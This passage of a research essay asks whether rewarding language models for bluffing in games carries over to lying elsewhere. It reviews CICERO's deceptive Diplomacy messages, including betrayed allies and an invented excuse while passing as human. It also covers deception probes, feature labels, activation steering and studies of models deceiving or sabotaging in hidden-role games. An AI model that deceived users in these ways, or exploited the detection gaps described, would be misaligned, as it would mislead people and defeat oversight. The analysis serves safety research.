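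### How CICERO's plans became messages

CICERO is a borderline case for the first premise because it played by writing English. In its game, Diplomacy, seven players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe in 1901. Before each turn they negotiate privately in pairs, and then all reveal their orders at once. A unit attacking alone usually can't dislodge an equal defender, so players need allies, but no agreement is binding. Self-play alone doesn't work well because an agent that practises only with copies of itself may develop habits, or even a private language, that human allies can't follow.

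*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes CICERO's two main parts, a dialogue model and a planner. The dialogue model is a language model with 2.7 billion weights, pretrained on text from the internet. Meta then fine-tuned it on almost 13 million messages from 40,408 online games of Diplomacy. The planner predicts what each player will do and chooses CICERO's orders.

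*Intents* connect the planner to the dialogue model. An intent is a set of planned moves for CICERO and for the player it is addressing. If the plan is for CICERO to move into Bulgaria with Italy's support, the dialogue model receives those moves along with the board and the conversation so far, and writes something like a request for that support. The planner recomputes the intents whenever CICERO sends or receives a message. At the end of the turn, CICERO plays its own moves from the most recent intents.

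For this to work, the dialogue model had to learn which messages go with which plans, but the recorded games contained only messages. Meta could not treat the moves that players went on to make as their plans, because players lie. Instead, it trained a second model to guess a player's moves from the conversation, using only turns in which the player seemed to have told the truth. According to the supplement to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), Meta used a language model to estimate how likely the next turn was to begin with complaints like "you lied to me last turn", and removed the 5% of turns with the highest scores.

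This second model then labelled every message in the dialogue model's training set with the moves that the message appeared to announce. If a human playing England promised to support France and then attacked, the label would probably still be "support France", because it came from the words of the message. The dialogue model therefore learned from liars as well as honest players, but even from the liars it mostly learned to announce the plan in the label. Meta could then make the dialogue model's messages honest by giving it CICERO's real plan.

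The match between CICERO's words and its plan covered only the current turn, because the planner chose CICERO's own moves for that turn alone. For later turns, Bakhtin and colleagues used a model that imitates what human players tend to do, partly to save time, so a promise about next year did not reflect any decision by the planner. The planner also chose which moves CICERO would propose to the other player, picking the ones that were best for CICERO among those the player might plausibly make.

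Once CICERO had given its word, the planner gave only a little weight to keeping it. It chose the action a with the highest value of

u(a) + λ log τ(a),

where u(a) is the expected result, τ(a) is the probability that a human who had taken part in the same conversations would play a, and λ is 0.003. Suppose that CICERO has promised to support England, and that a human in its place would keep the promise half the time and attack one time in a hundred. The second term then favours support by 0.003 × log(0.5/0.01), or about 0.012. If the planner measures results as a share of the game's total score, CICERO will attack whenever doing so adds more than 1.2 percentage points to its expected share. Its average share in its online games was 25.8%.

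### What Meta measured

Between August and October 2022, CICERO played 40 online games against 82 people and sent 5,277 messages. Its average score was more than twice theirs, and it ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had achieved this while keeping the agent "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners".

The most direct evidence for that claim comes from 126 game situations in which two expert players judged whether the dialogue model's message agreed with the agent's plan. 92.86% of the messages did, compared with 83.33% for a model without intents and 76.19% for one without intents or information about the board. The judges were members of the team and had picked the situations for being interesting, but they did not know which model had written which message.

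Before sending a message, CICERO also ran it through several filters. One removed messages that made its intended moves seem less likely, and in a separate test it caught 65% of the messages that contradicted the plan. If 7% of messages contradict the plan and the filter misses about a third of them, two or three in every hundred messages get through, or more than 100 of the 5,277. The estimate is rough because the two tests used different messages and the real games may have been easier.

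Another filter made CICERO less open. An honest message can reveal an attack to its victim, so CICERO estimated how each message would change the other players' behaviour and discarded those that lowered its expected result. Keeping quiet about an attack is not a lie, but the filter led CICERO to leave out truths it expected to hurt its position.

These checks all compared a message with CICERO's plan when the message was written, but did not measure how often CICERO later did what it had said it would do, which is what an ally cares about.

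### The transcripts

Park and colleagues found many cases of what they call deception in the published games. In one, CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany on an invasion of the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, CICERO told Germany that they could attack and that England thought it had French support.

In a second game, CICERO agreed with England to keep an area free of troops, but soon proposed to Germany that they attack England. Playing as Austria, it broke a non-aggression agreement with a human player controlling Russia. When the player asked why, CICERO replied that it had expected Russia to "take the guaranteed gains in Turkey" and then betray Austria.

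In the best-known example, an infrastructure failure at Meta took CICERO offline for ten minutes. When it returned, another player asked where it had been, and it replied that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

Live Science's *'Master of deception'* quotes Park's conclusion that Meta's AI "had learned to be a master of deception". Mike Lewis, one of CICERO's developers, had written on Twitter that it was designed to "never intentionally backstab", because every message matched the moves it planned at the time. Both statements could be true, since Park and colleagues collected examples of deception, while Meta counted how often CICERO's messages matched its plans. Neither reported how often the messages left players with false beliefs.

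### Did it lie or change its plan?

Lewis's defence depends on the word "currently". CICERO did change its plans in response to conversation. In an example from Bakhtin and colleagues, CICERO was playing France, which was fighting England, and proposed a truce. When England agreed, CICERO withdrew its fleet. When England answered with hostility, CICERO attacked Edinburgh. The attack did not make the offer a lie, because CICERO meant the offer when it made it.

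On this view, the betrayals in the transcripts are also changes of plan. Park and colleagues reply that the North Sea case can't be one, because CICERO made its promise to England only after it had agreed with Germany on the attack. For a human player, that order of events would come close to proving that the betrayal was planned. It is weaker evidence for CICERO, because its design carried plans from one message to the next only through the board and the text of the conversations. The planner could have switched from attack to defence while CICERO was writing to England and switched back when it wrote to Germany.

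The message to England might also have been one of those that contradicted the plan and got past the filters. A third possibility is that the planner never evaluated the promise. CICERO had offered to help *if* somebody invaded, and what it would do after an invasion depends partly on later turns, which the imitating model handled instead of the planner. Choosing between these explanations would require the intended moves that the planner supplied with each message, but the transcripts contain only the messages.

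If CICERO replanned, it may not have lied in the strict sense, because its promise to England matched its plan at the time. But it still wasn't honest, because it didn't warn England that the plan had changed, as a person could have. The filter that discarded harmful messages would tend to block such a warning, since telling England about the attack would make the attack less likely to work. The remark to Germany also shows that the dialogue model could describe England's mistake, whatever the earlier plan had been.

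Park and colleagues' definition of deception covers the case on any of these accounts. CICERO's play left allies with false beliefs about its moves, and the planner exploited the results because doing so improved its score. Park and colleagues also set a stricter standard, that an honest commitment must be kept, which is less convincing because someone who withdraws from an agreement openly and in good time breaks a promise without deceiving anybody.

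Replanning can't explain why CICERO said it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. Its intents cover moves on a map, so no part of the system checked the excuse against where CICERO had been. Park and colleagues suggest that the message served the goal of winning by building trust, but Bakhtin and colleagues note that CICERO did not model how its messages would affect a relationship over the course of a game. Imitation is a likelier explanation, because the dialogue model had learned what people write in online games, and people who disappear for ten minutes say they were on the phone. The statement was untrue, but it is doubtful that the model represented it as false, which a lie in the strict sense requires.

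According to the supplement, CICERO's opponents did not know that they were playing a program, partly because they might have treated it differently if they had. Meta had therefore already chosen to let the dialogue model pass as a person, and the model's excuse about an invented girlfriend extended that pretence.

### Could CICERO's lies have left the game?

The planner's part in CICERO's deception was as confined to its game as AlphaStar's bluffing. It worked out orders for armies and fleets, which are no use in dealing with a chair supplier. The dialogue model, by contrast, took in and produced text, and it had learned a good deal of English before it was trained on any Diplomacy games. If someone had removed it from CICERO and given it the supplier's email or the question about flood cover, it would have written a reply.

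CICERO's dialogue model might well have answered an insurance customer's question poorly, perhaps by proposing a Diplomacy alliance. It had only 2.7 billion weights, and Meta had trained it to expect a board position, a record of orders and a set of intents. But AlphaStar's network could not have answered at all, because it had no way to read the question. The dialogue model stayed in Diplomacy because Meta used it only there. The supplement to the CICERO paper says that any manipulation through intents was limited to plans in a board game, but that the developers could imagine the same technique being used to defraud someone of money.

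The dialogue model might have been less honest with the customer than it was before Diplomacy, because it had read millions of messages by people trying to outwit one another. But it had also learned from the labels to match its words to a supplied plan. Comparing it with the original model on ordinary questions would have been a reasonable test, but Bakhtin and colleagues evaluated it only on Diplomacy.

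Reinforcement learning shaped the estimates of moves and positions made by CICERO's planner, while its dialogue model learned only to predict human messages. No training step made the dialogue model more likely to write a sentence because that sentence had fooled the player controlling England and won the game.

| Learned part | What it encodes | What it can take in | What reward for winning changed |
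|---|---|---|---|
| Pluribus's table | Probabilities for groups of poker hands | Cards and bets | The table |
| AlphaStar's networks | Units, maps and the course of a game | StarCraft observations | The networks that give the orders |
| CICERO's planner | Diplomacy positions and likely moves | Boards and Diplomacy conversations | Its estimates of moves and positions |
| CICERO's dialogue model | English, and how Diplomacy players write | Any text | Nothing, as it learned by imitation |

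Pluribus has no general representations, AlphaStar's representations are specific to StarCraft II, and CICERO has general language ability but uses it only to play Diplomacy. The part of CICERO that learned to win couldn't write, so a separate language model wrote its messages and was never rewarded for winning. When a language model learns a game played through conversation by reinforcement, the same model writes the messages and is rewarded for winning.

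## Whether a language model represents a bluff and a lie in the same way

The second premise holds for a language model that learns a conversational game by reinforcement, since the weights it uses to bluff also store its French and arithmetic. But teaching the model more French verbs need not change how it divides, even though both abilities share weights. Training it to bluff could likewise leave its honesty unchanged if it represented a bluff differently from a lie to a customer.

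Researchers compare bluffs and lies by examining a model's *activations*, the long list of numbers each layer computes for each token (a word or a piece of one). If the same pattern appears in the activations when the model bluffs in a game and when it lies to a user, bluffing and lying share a representation, at least in part.

### Reading and changing activations

A researcher can test whether a language model represents a bluff like a lie by using a *linear probe*, a formula fitted to the model's activations on statements labelled honest or dishonest. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. For example, if a layer had only two activations per token, they might usually be near (1, 3) on honest statements and near (3, 1) on dishonest ones. The probe might then subtract the second number from the first and convert the difference d into a probability of dishonesty,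 1/(1 + e^(−d)), which gives 12% for the typical honest statement and 88% for the typical dishonest one. The researcher then applies the same probe, without refitting it, to activations recorded during a game. If bluffs are near (2.5, 1.5), which scores 73%, and honest remarks in the game score low, the probe also separates bluffs from honest remarks.

Researchers usually summarize a probe's performance with the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen deceptive example higher than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe with a high AUC can still work poorly as an alarm. *AgentDecept* (2026), a test of language models that use software tools, reports an AUC of 0.979 for a probe that looks for falsified claims. But the probe caught only 56.8% of deceptive runs at a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, and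 18.9% at a threshold that flagged 1%. These detection rates matter more to a company that wants an alarm, while the AUC is more useful for studying whether a model represents two kinds of deception similarly.

Unlike a probe, which can find only what its labels describe, a *sparse autoencoder* is trained without labels. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild each list of activations from a few entries in a large dictionary of patterns, called features. It might rebuild the activations for a false alibi as 2.0 × "spaceships" + 1.3 × "excuses", with tens of thousands of other features at zero. The features are named afterwards, often by a language model that reads the passages on which each one is most active. A feature labelled "deception" may therefore respond to passages about deception but stay inactive when the model being studied deceives.

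*Activation steering* changes a model's activations while it is writing. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) derived an honesty direction from 50 invented situations. In each, the model plays someone who has made a mistake, such as missing a security hole in a code review, and the affected user asks about it. The model answers twice, under instructions that differ only in the last line, which tells it either to report truthfully or to deflect. They fitted a probe to the two sets of answers to get the direction. In the two-number example, it would point from (3, 1) towards (1, 3).

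One of their methods leaves a token alone if it already lies on the honest side of the probe's dividing line. Otherwise it applies

h′ = h + (s − ρ)v,

where h is the token's activations, v is the honesty direction (with length 1), ρ is how far along v the token already lies, and s is the chosen target. With the target at the honest average, a token at (3, 1) moves to (1, 3), and the model continues writing from there.

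### Probes trained elsewhere, tested on impostors

In the video game Among Us, five crewmates do chores on a spaceship while two impostors secretly kill them. When somebody finds a body, the players talk and vote on whom to eject, so an impostor needs an alibi. The *Among Us* sandbox gave language models the rules without any examples of lying. GPT-4o-mini then rated every move for lying, defined in the study as saying something factually incorrect, and for deception, defined as misleading others on purpose by any statement or action.

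The developers trained their probes on layer 20 of Phi-4, a 40-layer Microsoft model, using the last ten tokens of each example. The examples came from four sets. TruthfulQA has factual questions with correct and incorrect answers. DishonestQA has the same questions and answers, plus an instruction to pretend to be honest or dishonest. RepEng, from earlier research on reading concepts from activations, also contrasts honest with dishonest text. The last set consists of moves from the game, labelled by whether the player was an impostor or a crewmate.

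The best-known scores are 0.90 for lying and 0.96 for deception, both on moves in the game. The paper's text attributes them to the DishonestQA probe, which would mean that a probe not trained on the game detected deception in it almost perfectly. The caption of the same chart attributes them to the probe trained on the game itself. The caption is probably right, since the text later calls the scores an upper bound on what probes trained outside the game could achieve. The caption also reports that the RepEng probe, which was trained outside the game, did only slightly worse on deception. So such probes do carry over to lies in the game, though 0.96 is probably not the figure to quote for this.

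Part of the success may also have a simpler explanation. An impostor's prompt tells the model that it is an impostor, so a probe could score well by detecting the role, whether or not the model was deceiving anyone at that moment. The developers acknowledge this possibility and suggest testing it by renaming the objects in the game.

*Rift* (2026) tested a wider range of cases. It trained a probe on one family of models and tested it on another, after converting the activations into a relative form shared by both families. The average AUC was 0.933. When the lies also came from a different kind of prompt, including a bluff game, the average fell to 0.821. That is a good score for a probe applied to both a new model and a new way of lying, but the drop suggests that some of what the probe had learned was specific to the original prompt.

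A model may represent different kinds of deception in partly overlapping ways, which would explain most of these results. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found that a single direction gave an AUC of only 0.61 to 0.80, and that probes needed three to five dimensions to pass 0.90. Two kinds of deception could share one of those dimensions and differ in the rest. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that the wording of the system prompt explained 70.6% of the variation in their performance. Picking the best all-purpose probe improved the AUC by 0.032, while matching the probe to the type of deception could have improved it by 0.108.

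### False statements that don't look like lies

The outside probes failed on TruthfulQA when its questions came without a system prompt. The *Among Us* paper suggests this is because a model fed an incorrect answer is not necessarily deceiving anyone. To check, the developers gave Phi-4 the start of a false answer and let it continue. Asked what happens if you cross your eyes for too long, it wrote that they would get tired and sore, not that they would get stuck. On another question, it kept the false claim that Henry VIII is holding a turkey leg in his portrait, so the check only partly supports the explanation.

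This bears on the earlier argument that models are not dishonest in the way humans are. A person who lies usually knows it and will defend the lie when challenged. A model may have learned to produce a false sentence after a certain kind of question, without representing the sentence as deceptive. Two false answers could look the same to a customer but come from quite different activity in the network.

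If that is right, the second premise needs narrowing. Training a model to lie in Among Us could strengthen whatever it uses to deceive knowingly without affecting the everyday errors and exaggerations of an assistant. The training would not make a chatbot more likely to repeat a myth about flood cover, but it might make it more likely to knowingly misstate the cover to make a sale.

### Features with the right labels

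In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) obtained much less encouraging results from sparse autoencoders. They adapted the board game Secret Hitler, in which a hidden dictator tries to win without being identified. The model joins a scripted game at round six as the dictator, and the other players demand to know its allegiance. A law in the game forbids lying, but the next president can pardon offenders. All 38 models tested lied at least once, although some had as few as two trials.

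They then checked whether features with labels like "deception and betrayal" became active during the lies. In Gemma, a Google model, these features were mostly inactive, and only one, for secrecy in interactions, responded reliably. In Llama 3.3 70B, they turned more than 100 deception-related features up or down. In a version of the game without political terms, the model still claimed to be a Snail when its role was Slugmaster. Adjusting a feature for bananas in the same way did stop the model from mentioning them.

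Some of the *Among Us* developers' features worked better. One labelled "The assistant should promote and embody honesty" separated impostors from crewmates with an AUC of 0.967, and "Acts of deception and dishonesty" reached 0.851. But four of the five honesty features scored exactly 0.5. A feature labelled "Contexts involving deception, lying, or questioning truthfulness" scored 0.182, so it was usually more active for the honest players.

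Much of the disagreement probably comes from how the two teams found their features. DeLeeuw and colleagues searched by label, while the *Among Us* team picked features that responded differently to honest and dishonest answers and then tested them on the game. A label is another model's guess about what a feature does, so a dictionary can contain a useful deception feature with an unhelpful label. The failure in Secret Agenda is therefore evidence against trusting the labels, but only weak evidence that the model encodes game lies separately.

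DeLeeuw and colleagues did find a clear separation in a different experiment, where they ignored labels and compared all the activity at once. Using 149 prompts about insider trading, they could distinguish replies that carried out the trade from refusals. The features that differed most concerned securities regulation, trade execution and quantities in structured data. These features may have differed because the model was writing a trade order, in which case they would not help detect a lie told by a Slugmaster.

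### Steering game players towards honesty

The honesty direction from the 50 workplace confessions gives a more direct test, because it comes from assistant work and can be applied to a game. Herbster and colleagues steered only the two impostors in Among Us, using Llama 3.3 70B. The impostors' win rate fell from 51% to 5% with the method described above, and to 20% with a gentler one. The sandbox's developers had reported that steering did not work there. Herbster and colleagues think better training examples and a better choice of layer largely explain why their results differed from earlier failures.

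A steered model might win less often because it plays badly rather than because it lies less. The stronger method did lower Llama's scores on general tests, apparently because ordinary text also fell near or below the honesty threshold. But the gentler method, which preserved ability best, still cut the win rate by more than half, so poor play is unlikely to explain all of the effect.

*Four Bridges* applied the same kind of steering to a game with no assigned villain. Four players each choose a room. Three rooms contain food, which is worth most to a player who is alone in the room, and a player who enters the fourth, the "death room", loses a point. One player privately knows which room is the death room. Across eight frontier models, the informed player deceived the others in 73% of games.

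Most of the deception in the study was not lying. The study counts it as deception when the informed player keeps quiet and lets someone else take the death room. Claude Opus 5 proposed that room to another player in 90% of its games, and Grok 4.6 most often withheld what it knew. Only one game in 392 was classed under false statements about a room's safety or the player's own knowledge.

In a variant of the game, every player learned that one of them knew the answer. Claude Opus 5's deception rate fell from 100% to 18%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 90% to zero. The number of games with false statements rose from one to 42, and Grok 4.6 accounted for 28 of them. Nearly all the false statements were denials of having the information. Several models that readily steered a rival into the wrong room seldom lied once the others knew that somebody had the answer. For these models, at least, misleading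 by suggestion and lying outright are separate behaviors, though they may have something in common inside the network.

The study tested two remedies on a smaller open model, Qwen3.6-27B, in the role of the informed player. One was Herbster and colleagues' steering, applied at increasing strength. The other, CATCH, fine-tunes the model towards honest answers while disturbing its inputs, to make the training harder to undo. Both had been developed on the self-report scenarios, which contain no games.

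| Qwen3.6-27B as the informed player | Games with deception | Games in which another player entered the death room | Games in which it had a food room alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 86% | 92% | 80% |
| Steering, strength 0 | 67% | 80% | 76% |
| Steering, strength 12 | 35% | 69% | 71% |
| Steering, strength 24 | 4% | 12% | 35% |
| Steering, strength 36 | 0% | 0% | 27% |
| CATCH | 6% | 22% | 37% |

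Strength 0 still moves tokens to the honest average, so it is a weak dose and not a placebo. Each row covers 49 games.

Teaching a model to admit that it had missed a security hole also made it warn rivals about a room in a game, so its conduct in games probably has something in common with its conduct as an assistant. But the common element might be a general readiness to volunteer information rather than a representation of lying. The training examples treated omission as dishonest, and the game rewarded that kind of omission. The steered model also did worse in the game, which *Four Bridges* attributes mainly to rivals acting on its warnings, though it can't rule out some loss of ability. The evidence comes from only one model and two remedies built from the same data.

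### The sentence that commits a model

Steering from workplace confessions to games runs in the opposite direction from the worry about poker and insurance. Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, have evidence that runs from a game to other work. They built five settings in which deception pays but no prompt asks for it:

- Bluff, a card game in which a player lays cards face down and announces their rank, truthfully or not
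- a maze, with a guide who earns money for each instruction
- investment advice, with the highest commission on the worst product
- car sales, with a seller who knows the defects
- a job negotiation, in which a candidate may invent a better offer from elsewhere

The seller who knows about the faulty brakes is not far from the insurance chatbot.

Merrill and Srivastava looked for the point in a model's written reasoning at which it becomes likely to deceive. They cut the reasoning off at various sentences and had the model finish it 50 times from each cut. They counted a sentence as a commitment point if the rate of deceptive endings jumped by more than 30 percentage points after it, which is about three standard errors with 50 samples on each side. For example, if 10 of the 50 endings are deceptive after the fourth sentence and 35 after the fifth, the rate has jumped from 20% to 70%, so the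 fifth sentence is a commitment point.

Many deceptive answers had no commitment point. Among four open reasoning models, the share of deceptive reasoning that contained one ranged from 16.0% for GPT-OSS-20B to 58.2% for R1-Distill Qwen-7B. These points tended to come somewhat past the middle of the reasoning. Human readers who could name a moment of decision chose the same sentence as the method 96.8% of the time.

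The words at these points have little in common between settings. Merrill and Srivastava trained predictors on four settings and tested them on the fifth, and predictors that used only the words reached an AUC of at most 0.544. Predictors that used activations reached 0.645 to 0.714, and those that used measures of attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier parts of the text, reached 0.641 to 0.729. The most useful attention measures tracked which parts of the text the model attended to and how that changed from one sentence to the next. Combining activations with attention measures raised the best AUC to 0.755.

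These scores are well above chance but leave a lot unexplained. Predictors for the points at which a model commits to honesty did about as well from the same attention measures (0.660 to 0.711), so part of what carries over from the card game to the car lot may be a general pattern of committing to a decision rather than anything specific to deception.

A second experiment addresses this by changing the model's activations. Merrill and Srivastava looked for the attention heads, small components of the model's attention, that mattered most to the deceptive sentence in Bluff. They then copied those heads' activations from an honest continuation of the same reasoning into the deceptive run. Copying 8 to 128 heads, depending on the model (0.8% to 8.3% of the total), reduced the probability of the deceptive sentence in Bluff by 45.5% to 75.4%. In the other four settings, copying the same heads,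 chosen only on Bluff, reduced it by 30.7% to 77.3%. Random sets of the same number of heads usually reduced it by less than 15%.

This is the strongest evidence here that a bluff in a game and concealment from a customer use some of the same machinery. It is weaker for GPT-OSS-20B, because a control that pushed its heads towards deception also halved the probability of the deceptive sentence in the other settings, so some of the effect in that model must be general disruption. Copying also lowers the probability of one particular sentence, and the model might still deceive in different words. When Merrill and Srivastava steered R1-Distill Qwen-7B for its first 50 tokens, then let it finish unsteered, deception fell only from 63.0% to 51.9%. Their labels are also crude in places, since any move off the shortest path in the maze counts as deceptive, even if the guide is just bad at mazes.

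Players of the card game Bluff mislead by announcing a false rank, which is a statement, like the murder denial in *Hoodwinked*, whereas poker players can bluff just by betting. None of these experiments examined a model that bluffs only by betting. Such a model might represent a large bet on a weak hand as deception, or as a calculation about pot sizes, as Brown described Pluribus doing. The case that models encode bluffs and lies in the same way is therefore much stronger for verbal bluffs than for bets.

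### A common concept and a common habit

Even an honest assistant needs to represent deception, for example to recognise a phishing email and warn a customer about it. It would be efficient for the network to use the same representation for emails, card games and its own replies. Finding that representation in a model therefore doesn't show that the model is inclined to lie. In *AgentDecept*, a probe read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash while that model processed records of runs by Gemini, a different model. The probe detected falsification from these activations even though GLM-4.7-Flash had not falsified anything itself.

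Fine-tuning can also change how often a model is honest without much changing how its activations represent honesty. Herbster and colleagues tested a copy of Llama 3.3 whose honesty score on the MASK benchmark had fallen from 56.3% to 46.2% after fine-tuning on risky financial advice. The honesty direction extracted from the original model still worked on the fine-tuned copy and raised its score to 79.4%.

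*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) also found that the ability to read a representation of deception does not always go with the ability to control behaviour through it. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) adds that even successful control does not establish the motive. For example, an intervention that makes a model more truthful does not show that its earlier false answers came from a preference for misleading people.

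For the third premise, the important question is what a reward for bluffing does to a shared representation. A toy model with two adjustable numbers shows why the answer isn't obvious. Let the probability of deceiving be

p = 1/(1 + e^(−(b + c·g))),

where g is 1 in the game and 0 everywhere else. The number b is a general tendency to deceive, and c is an extra tendency that applies only in the game. If b = −4 and c = 0, the model deceives 1.8% of the time in both places.

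When training rewards deception in the game, each step raises b and c by the same amount, because both contribute equally to the game's result. By the time the model deceives on 90% of its turns in the game, b + c is about 2.2, with b at −0.9 and c at 3.1. The model now also deceives 29% of the time outside the game, though training never rewarded that. If training also rewards honest answers to users, those examples push b back down and c rises to compensate. With b at −4 and c at 6.2, the model bluffs just as often in the game but deceives users as rarely as it did at the start.

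If a model encoded bluffs and lies entirely separately, there would be no shared b for the reward to move. A shared representation makes it possible for the effect of rewarding bluffs to reach lies, and the rest of the training determines how far it spreads. A real network, with billions of weights, might learn either arrangement or something in between. A probe applied before game training can't show which, because the same pattern for deception could appear in either case.

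## What language models carry from games to other tasks

Since 2025, several teams have trained language models on games and then tested them on unrelated tasks, hoping that the games would teach the models to reason. The tests covered mathematics, science and logic, so they measured the models' abilities but not their honesty.

### Maths scores after TicTacToe and poker

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models on three text games: TicTacToe, Kuhn's three-card poker and Simple Negotiation, in which two players trade resources that each values differently. One model played both sides, writing out its reasoning before each move. The winner received 1 and the loser −1, or both received 0 for a draw.

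Training then makes the winner's text more likely and the loser's less likely, by an amount that depends on

A = R − b,

where R is the result and b is the recent average for that seat in that game. If the player who moves first has lately averaged 0.2, a win counts as 0.8 and a loss as −1.2, which stops an advantage of the seat from passing for good play. When Liu and colleagues left out this correction, the models gradually stopped reasoning. Their answers shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and their maths scores fell from 35% to 12%.

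After 400 training steps, Liu and colleagues gave the models eight standard tests: six in mathematics, one in graduate-level science and one covering many academic subjects. The table shows the models' average scores. For comparison, the researchers also trained copies to imitate 25,000 winning games played by a larger model.

| Model | Before training | After imitating games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
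| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

Training on Kuhn's poker alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score to 43.4%, nearly as high as training on all three games. To find out how the training helped, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 classify the reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 maths solutions. Late in training, the models worked case by case in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions. They calculated expected values in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions, presumably because fewer maths problems call for it. In one poker example, a player with a Jack faces a bet, works out that calling loses two chips and folding loses one, and folds.

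Models trained on different games also learned somewhat different skills. Liu and colleagues trained a specialist on each of the three games and had the specialists play one another at games none of them had seen. The TicTacToe specialist won 56.0% of its games of Snake, which involves positions on a board. The poker specialist won 91.7% at Pig Dice, a game of chance. The negotiation specialist won 55.8% at Truth and Deception, in which one player tries to persuade the other to choose a false statement.

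The large gains in the table are all from base models, which have learned to continue text but have not been trained as assistants. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has had assistant training, gained two points. The base model won 0.2% of its Pig Dice games against Gemini-2.0-Flash. Every game-trained version won at least 97.6%, but so did an ordinary instruction-tuned model with no game training. Part of the base models' gain therefore probably came from learning to work through a question and give a usable answer, which assistant training also teaches. Adding poker to the training of a finished chatbot should produce a gain closer to Llama's two points.

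Regret minimization solves the same poker game with a table of twelve probabilities, which is no use for a maths problem. In *SPIRAL*, the reward made the model more likely to write certain kinds of sentences, such as those that list the cases and compare their payoffs, and a model can write the same kind of sentence about a maths problem. So game training can change a general model outside the game, at least in its abilities.

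### Rules of thumb and general methods

A model could also win at cards by learning things that are useless anywhere else. Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, argue that a reward for winning can't distinguish a rule of thumb like "King beats Queen" from a general method like enumerating cases, so self-play may strengthen either. They kept the same three games but had GPT-4 grade the reasoning, and the grades change how much each result counts:

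A′ = A × φ + 0.2 × ψ.

The grade φ runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the reasoning uses general concepts, has a clear structure and appeals to principles. The grade ψ runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when the reasoning deepens over the game, adapts to the opponent and stays consistent. If ψ is 0, a win worth 0.8 counts in full when φ is 1 and not at all when φ is 0. A loss also doesn't count when both grades are 0, so the method mostly ignores rules of thumb instead of discouraging them.

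Feng and colleagues also reran the *SPIRAL* method on Qwen3-4B-Base. It left the score on one competition-maths test, AIME24, at 10% and lowered another, AMC-23, from 50% to 45%. Their own method reached 20% and 60%. Both tests are short, and the rise from 10% to 20% on AIME24's 30 problems is only three more correct answers. The rerun also improved on the untrained model in seven of nine tests, including one set of maths and science problems where the score rose from 24.3% to 42.3%. Five people rated the reasoning in game transcripts for abstraction, without knowing which model had written them. Their scores out of 5 were 2.48 before training, 3.24 after the *SPIRAL* method and 4.06 after Feng and colleagues' own. Plain self-play evidently teaches some reasoning that carries over to other tasks and some that doesn't, and a grader can increase the share that does.

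The raters' guide gives the lowest score to reasoning such as "I should bluff because that's what poker players do". A model that learned only this about bluffing probably wouldn't bluff outside poker, for example when a customer asks about flood insurance. But a model might instead learn to work out what each possible statement would earn and then make the most profitable one. That method would earn a high φ because it is general, and it also applies to selling insurance. The scoring doesn't consider whether the reasoning involves misleading someone, so a signal designed to favour reasoning that carries over to other tasks could favour a harmful habit along with useful ones. Feng and colleagues didn't test for this.

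### Many more games

In *GAMESMITH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write new two-player games in the style of the three in *SPIRAL*. To catch mistakes, they had a model from another family reprogram each game from its written rules, and they rejected the game if the two versions ever gave different winners. Some of the 26 remaining games involve betting on hidden cards, so bluffing could help a player win.

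Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model, first imitated the written play of a larger one, Qwen3-32B, and then improved by self-play. Its average score on 13 tests rose from 45.5% to 62.5% after imitation and 64.9% after self-play, so imitation produced most of the gain. When it instead imitated the larger model on ordinary reasoning problems, with the same amount of text, it reached 60.8%, nearly as high as with games.

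Li and colleagues also trained a model on the teacher's moves without its reasoning. Its score fell to 28.8%, well below where it started. That fits the explanation that models apply the reasoning they write out in games to other tasks, while good moves alone don't help them there.

Increasing the number of game families from 4 to 23, with the amount of training text fixed, raised the average score from 59.1% to 63.5%. The benefit also depended on the model. Mistral-Nemo-Instruct, already an assistant model, scored higher after training on ordinary reasoning problems (53.7%) than after training on the new games (47.9%). A developer may have reasons to use a wide range of games, but it isn't clear that any of them need to involve bluffing.

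### Better reasoning and less honesty

These gains measure ability rather than disposition, so none of them is evidence that a model has become less honest. In Web of Lies, one of Li and colleagues' tests, the model works out who is telling the truth from what several people say about one another. A higher score shows that the model follows such puzzles better, but not whether it would say something false itself.

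Getting better at a game about lying doesn't necessarily show that a model has learned to deceive. Liu and colleagues' base model won 49.6% of its games of Truth and Deception against Gemini-2.0-Flash. The version trained only on poker won 81.6%, but the version trained only on TicTacToe, where both players see the whole board, won 79.9%. Nearly all of the improvement must come from something that TicTacToe also teaches, such as following the rules or giving a clear answer.

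Training on conversational games gives less reassuring results, though these also come from games. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, the trained model came to favour accusations that the game record couldn't refute over factual claims that other players could check. That would be a bad habit in an assistant, because users often can't check its claims. Reinforcement learning also made the model more willing to sabotage in Resistance, a hidden-role game outside the training set. Playing a spy, it sabotaged 64% of missions before this training and 98% after 180 steps. As the model became more specialised with further training, the rate dropped back to 60%, and the spies' wins fell from 52 out of 60 to 27.

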